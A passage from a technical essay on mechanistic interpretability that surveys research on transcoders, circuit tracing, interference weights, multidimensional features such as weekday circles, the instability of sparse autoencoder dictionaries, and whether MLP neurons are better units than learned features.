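An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network. Explaining a computation also requires knowing how features at one point produce features at the next. If an MLP layer lies between them, the effect of one feature on another passes through many polysemantic neurons and depends on which other features are active.

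A transcoder replaces the MLP layer. It has the same encoder and decoder structure as an SAE, but it takes the MLP's input x and learns to predict the MLP's output. Its loss is ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖², where ŷ is the transcoder's prediction, plus a penalty that keeps the features sparse.

This is why Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, chose transcoders over SAEs. For a given prompt, they fixed the attention patterns and the scaling factors used in normalisation at their values in the original model. The input to each transcoder feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, each equal to the earlier feature's activity multiplied by the weight of the link. Researchers can use these contributions to draw a graph of how the model reached its answer.

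In one example, an 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph showed paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and from there to features that promote "DAG". It did not show why attention heads attended to those words, because the method takes the attention patterns as given.

Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained versions with up to 10 million features for the 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the largest version for the 18-layer model replaced all its MLP layers, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts on which the original was wrong or more than 80%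 confident, so it was harder than ordinary text. For each graph, they added a correction for whatever the transcoder missed on that prompt. This guarantees the same output but not the same mechanism, so they also tested the graphs by changing the activity of features in the original model. The effects generally agreed with the graphs, with some exceptions.

### Whether each parameter links two features

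Olah's remark that each parameter would connect just two features would be true if each feature had its own neuron. With a learned dictionary, each direct link between two features depends on many parameters, and each of those parameters also affects many other links. If one feature writes to the residual stream along a direction d and another reads from it along e, the direct link between them is the sum e₁d₁ + e₂d₂ + …, which researchers call a virtual weight.

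Superposition also creates links that serve no purpose. Since the directions aren't exactly perpendicular, e and d usually overlap a little even if the two features are unrelated. Olah and colleagues call these links interference weights and discuss two main ways to define them. An interference weight could be the difference between the observed weight and the one that a larger network without superposition would have, or it could be any weight whose removal wouldn't make the model's predictions worse.

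Olah and colleagues' simplest toy model compresses 100 features into 20 dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. With so few dimensions, the model can't link each feature only to itself, which would give 100 useful weights and 9,900 zeros. If every feature's direction has length 1, the root-mean-square size of those other 9,900 weights, called interference weights, must be at least 0.2. When they trained a second model from a different starting point, the useful weights were clearly positive in both models, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Bricken and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in the weights from their Arabic feature to output tokens.

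One could separate the two kinds of weight by size in this toy model, but the sizes overlapped in a more complicated one with 128 features in 16 dimensions. Olah and colleagues think it may be possible to ignore interference weights when checking whether a model is aligned, but they are not fully convinced. These weights affect the model's output, and someone trying to make the model fail might exploit them.

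*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, the 2026 study that found the useless link from "IN" to "utions", measured the problem in a trained transformer. The researchers replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder of 4,096 features and calculated all the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This turned 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. They measured each weight's effectiveness, which is how much it changes the model's output. For a sample of the weights, they also estimated helpfulness, which is how much worse the predictions become without the weight.

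The largest weights were sometimes the right ones to interpret. A feature for Chinese text was linked most strongly to pieces of Chinese characters, and those links were helpful. But a feature that responded mainly to the ends of French and other European words was linked most strongly to Arabic script, and those links were useless or harmful. A weight's effectiveness was a better guide than its size. In every group of weights, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed at moderate levels of effectiveness.

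Even a perfect filter would leave many weights to interpret. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, although many of these effects were tiny or uncertain. About 2.4% of the weights accounted for 90% of the total benefit, but that is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times as many as the original model's parameters. When the researchers kept only the most effective virtual weights, about as many as the model had parameters, the model's predictions became much worse.

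Knowing the features makes individual links easier to interpret, but even a single-layer network still has too many links to read in full. The researchers suspect this is partly because of the units they chose. Some of their transcoder features were still polysemantic, and they think a different set of features might let them discard many more of the weights.

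## Whether learned features are the right variables

Anyone looking for better features needs a definition of a feature. Olah admits that a satisfying one is surprisingly hard to find, and he considers four candidates in the Q&A at the end of the essay.

### What counts as a feature

Olah wants a definition of "feature" that includes "car" but not "car and cat", which seems to be an arbitrary mixture. It should also include properties that people don't understand. For example, a network might tell two breeds of dog apart by a texture that nobody has noticed.

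| Definition of a feature | "Car" | "Car and cat" | The unnoticed texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A meaningful property that people can articulate, encoded as a direction | Yes | Depends on what "meaningful" means | No |
| Any function of the input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An independent unit into which the representation decomposes | Yes | No, if cars and cats are separate units | Yes |
| Something the network would give a neuron to if it had enough neurons | Probably | Probably not | Yes |

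Defining a feature as any function of the input is too broad to be useful, because every mixture qualifies. The definition based on articulable properties is too narrow, and it doesn't clearly exclude mixtures either, since "car and cat" is easy to articulate.

Olah prefers to define features as independent units, though he concedes that this is fuzzier. "Independent" could describe how features occur in the data or how the network uses them. Cars and cats appear in photographs more or less independently, but a network might use them only together, for example to recognise driveways. Then the mixture would be the unit that matters to the computation.

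The definition based on extra neurons is hard to apply because it refers to a network that doesn't exist. It also sets no limit on the number of extra neurons. With more neurons, a network might replace its car neuron with separate ones for vans and taxis, and then "car" would no longer qualify as a feature.

### Whether a variable can have several dimensions

Only the first definition in the table requires a feature to be a direction. Programs often store one variable in several memory locations, as with the two parts of a complex number, and a network could do something similar.

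In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for features of this kind. They call a multidimensional feature reducible if rotating and shifting its axes can split it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. For example, latitude and longitude might be statistically independent, while separate directions for each breed of dog might never be active together.

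The seven days of the week, spaced evenly around a circle, can't be split in either way. If the circle has radius 1 and Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday is at about (0.62, 0.78). Knowing one coordinate narrows the other to at most two values, however one rotates the axes.

An SAE can reconstruct such a circle with few active features only if it has many directions pointing to different parts of the circle. Engels and colleagues therefore grouped similar SAE directions and examined what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 they found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each in the right order. In Mistral 7B they found circles for days and months.

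They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125 right. GPT-2 did no better than guessing, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues fitted a circle to the activations at the word for the day or month. They moved the point on the circle to a different day and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over all the prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing all the layer's activations at that word. The plane they had found with the SAE worked almost as well as the fitted one. This is good evidence that the circle carries the information about the day.

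Engels and colleagues found few other such features that they could interpret, and don't know whether this is because few exist or because their method misses them.

In a July 2024 Anthropic update, Olah responded that earlier writing on superposition had confused two claims: that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly. Features behave linearly if a network represents two of them together by adding their vectors, and represents a more intense feature by lengthening its vector. A circle whose points represent days can meet both conditions. Each point defines a ray from the origin, and moving outward along that ray represents the same day more intensely.

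Olah thinks linearity matters much more than whether features are one-dimensional. If linearity failed, researchers would have to reconsider how to interpret weights at all. Multidimensional features would require little change, because the link between two of them would be a small matrix instead of a single number.

One could still describe the circle as seven ordinary features, one for each day. Olah suggests that continuity would be evidence against this description, for example if "midnight on Tuesday" lay between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues found something close to this in Mistral 7B, where activations for "very late" on a day were shifted towards the next day and those for "very early" towards the previous one.

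### Whether everything a network knows is a feature

Some interpretability researchers doubt that everything a network represents can be broken down into interpretable features, even if features can have more than one dimension. Finding many interpretable directions shows that some of the information takes this form, but not that all of it does.

A variable may have a clear role in a computation without corresponding to anything in the input or output. A program's loop counter is an example. If a language model had such a counter, a researcher who looked for a common theme in the texts that activated it would probably find nothing. The counter would still be an independent unit in Olah's sense, so this is a problem more for the usual way of labelling features than for his definition.

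A deeper problem is that a system can behave as if it knew something without storing it anywhere. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this tacit representation. Suppose a chess program prefers one move to another because it has searched millions of later positions and the average result was better. It stores positions and scores, but no variable holds the reason the move is good. In the same way, a model might consistently pursue a goal through many separate habits, and someone who looked for that goal in a list of its features would not find it.

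The chess program does have variables, however, and anyone reverse engineering it would need to identify them. The example shows that a list of variables doesn't explain a program by itself. Olah accepts this in his essay, where he says that one must also understand the operations that act on them. The objection is a bigger problem for the hope that researchers could show a model is safe by cataloguing its features.

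### Whether the dictionary is unique

If a network has a definite set of variables, different searches should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. When the SAEs had about 131,000 features for one layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between runs.

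Features reappeared more consistently across training runs in a study of smaller dictionaries on a smaller model. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared almost every time, a smaller group almost never did, and relatively few were in between.

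The stable features also mattered more to the model's predictions. Removing them did far more harm than removing four times as many unstable features, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features more often responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. When Gerasimov and colleagues built a new dictionary from the features that reappeared most often, it reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one.

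They also found that the unstable features in different runs occupied much the same part of the activation space. Their explanation is that the runs find the same subspace but different directions within it. Multidimensional features could cause this, because if a feature is a circle, for example, no direction in its plane is special. But the subspace's effective dimension is about 60% of the full space's, so the overlap is much weaker evidence for multidimensional features than a match on many separate planes would be.

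A dictionary also depends on how many features the researcher asks for. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) calls a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its features don't divide further). The paper compares GPT-2 SAEs that have between 768 and 98,304 features.

To test completeness, they inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed information. Others made it worse because the smaller SAE already represented the same thing, so it was counted twice. They could swap these features for the corresponding ones in the smaller SAE.

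Researchers tested whether features are atomic by training another SAE on the feature directions themselves. A feature for Einstein was roughly a sum of directions for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. This shows that the direction can be broken into other directions, but not necessarily that the model treats Einstein as only a combination of them. A model that associates the name with relativity needs something specific to Einstein, since there are many other famous German scientists.

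The sparsity penalty used to train SAEs is a reason to expect features that combine others. With the four colours and four shapes of the earlier example, a small SAE can learn eight features and use two for each object, such as "blue" and "square". A larger SAE can learn all 16 combinations and use one for each object, which is sparser but takes twice as many features as describing colour and shape separately.

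Making dictionaries larger therefore doesn't reliably produce the right features, even though small dictionaries are incomplete. The July 2024 Anthropic update noted that an SAE with 13 million features had features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while Claude also knew about small coffee shops there. Olah inferred that there were probably at least 100 times as many features left to find. But this estimate assumes that each thing a model knows has its own feature, and a model might represent a coffee shop by combining more general features.

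Two reverse engineers can choose different variables without either being wrong. For example, one may describe a point by its x and y coordinates and the other by its angle and distance from the origin. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard an SAE's features as a useful decomposition rather than a list of what the model truly uses.

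### Whether researchers gave up on neurons too early

Neurons avoid this problem because the network itself defines them. The case against neurons rested partly on comparisons with SAE features, and some of those comparisons used the wrong coordinates.

An MLP layer multiplies its neurons' activations by a matrix to produce its output. Researchers comparing circuits had used the coordinates of that output as their baseline. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the neuron activations instead.

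One study tested how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". For each kind of unit, including neuron activations and MLP outputs, it estimated each unit's effect on the choice between the singular and plural verb, kept the most important units, and set the rest to their average values. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP outputs.

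The outputs are a linear function of the activations, so the difference can't be due to information that the activations lack. Arora and colleagues suggest that the nonlinear function causes it by giving the neuron activations a privileged basis, which the outputs don't have. Each layer of this model has 14,336 neurons and 4,096 output coordinates. If one neuron tracks whether the subject is plural, a circuit can preserve its effect by including that neuron, but may need thousands of output coordinates to do the same, because the neuron writes to nearly all of them. A more direct test would be to rotate the neuron activations at random, as Zhou and colleagues did when they counted concept detectors in an image network, and see whether the circuits grow.

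The neuron circuits were still somewhat larger than SAE circuits until Arora and colleagues changed how they estimated importance. Their new method replaces each nonlinear operation with a linear approximation for the given input, then calculates every unit's effect in one pass. With this method, about 200 neurons almost fully reproduced the behaviour, on a par with SAE features. Without those neurons, the model largely lost its ability to choose the right verb.

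A small circuit can still be hard to understand. One of the most important neurons was positive for the English word "it" and negative for various Russian nouns and pronouns. Arora and colleagues also traced how the chat version of the model answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Of the 257 neurons in that circuit, they picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. This shows that some neurons have understandable roles, but we learn little from it about the other 234.

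Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that transcoders often learn features that match individual neurons. They treated each neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations. They counted a feature as a match if its read and write directions were both close to those of the same neuron.

In 13 publicly available transcoders, for models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, neuron features usually made up about half or more of all feature activations two-thirds of the way through the model, with a range of 38% to 83%. They were a much smaller share of the dictionary, but were active more than ten times as often as other features. In one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B, they were 9% of the features and 64% of the activations. This helps reconcile the result with Nanda's finding that only about 4% of SAE features were each explained well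 by a single neuron, since Nanda counted features rather than activations.

The share also depends on how researchers train the transcoder. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their own transcoders for the same layer of Gemma 3 4B with a different sparsity rule, neuron features made up only 13–25% of activations.

Neuron features were nevertheless the most likely to reappear. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders with 32,000 features each from different starting points, about 9,800 features appeared in both, including 7,600 neuron features. With a million features each, the transcoders shared only about 22,000, and just under half of those were neuron features. Many of the remaining features had barely moved from their random starting directions during training.

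They also tried replacing each MLP layer with its most active neurons. After a correction, this model matched the original's predictions more closely than a model built from transcoders did, although the neurons reconstructed the layers' outputs less accurately. The comparison somewhat favours neurons, because the correction was a linear map trained partly to match the original model's predictions, whereas ordinary transcoders are trained only to match the layer's output.

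A transcoder imitates a layer whose output is a sum of contributions from neurons, so a good imitation unsurprisingly contains some of them. Those neurons may still be hard for people to understand. Shabalin and Piotrowski gave a language model ten text excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, and asked it which unit a further excerpt belonged to. When the excerpts came only from the strongest activations, the model was about as accurate for neurons as for transcoder features. When they came from the whole range of activations, it was noticeably less accurate for neurons. So the neurons are still polysemantic, and the favourable result for the strongest activations has the same limitation as the early tests that looked only at what activated a neuron most strongly.

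Neurons are also weaker in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, the share of activations from neuron features rises from near zero in the first layers to over 50% in the middle layers. The difference is clearest for two-word phrases such as "social security". For each of 1,500 phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the unit in the first six layers that best distinguished the phrase from near misses. They then checked whether the text that activated that unit most strongly contained the phrase.

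| Model | Units | Phrases isolated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | Neurons | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Transcoder features | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Neurons | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Features of an ordinary transcoder | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B | Features of a transcoder trained at many dictionary sizes at once | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Neurons in its expert subnetworks | 20.1% |

Transcoders can clearly isolate phrases that neurons don't, but the 75.6% figure is for one transcoder, and another kind of transcoder did hardly better than neurons. Gemma 4 26B has many expert subnetworks and activates only a few for each token. Its neurons did almost as well as the better Qwen transcoder, perhaps because the model has so many neurons.

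Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents these phrases as separate features. But they found one case where a transcoder seemed to clarify what neurons were doing. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in one layer were active. The transcoder combined the directions of two to four neurons into features that responded only to red.
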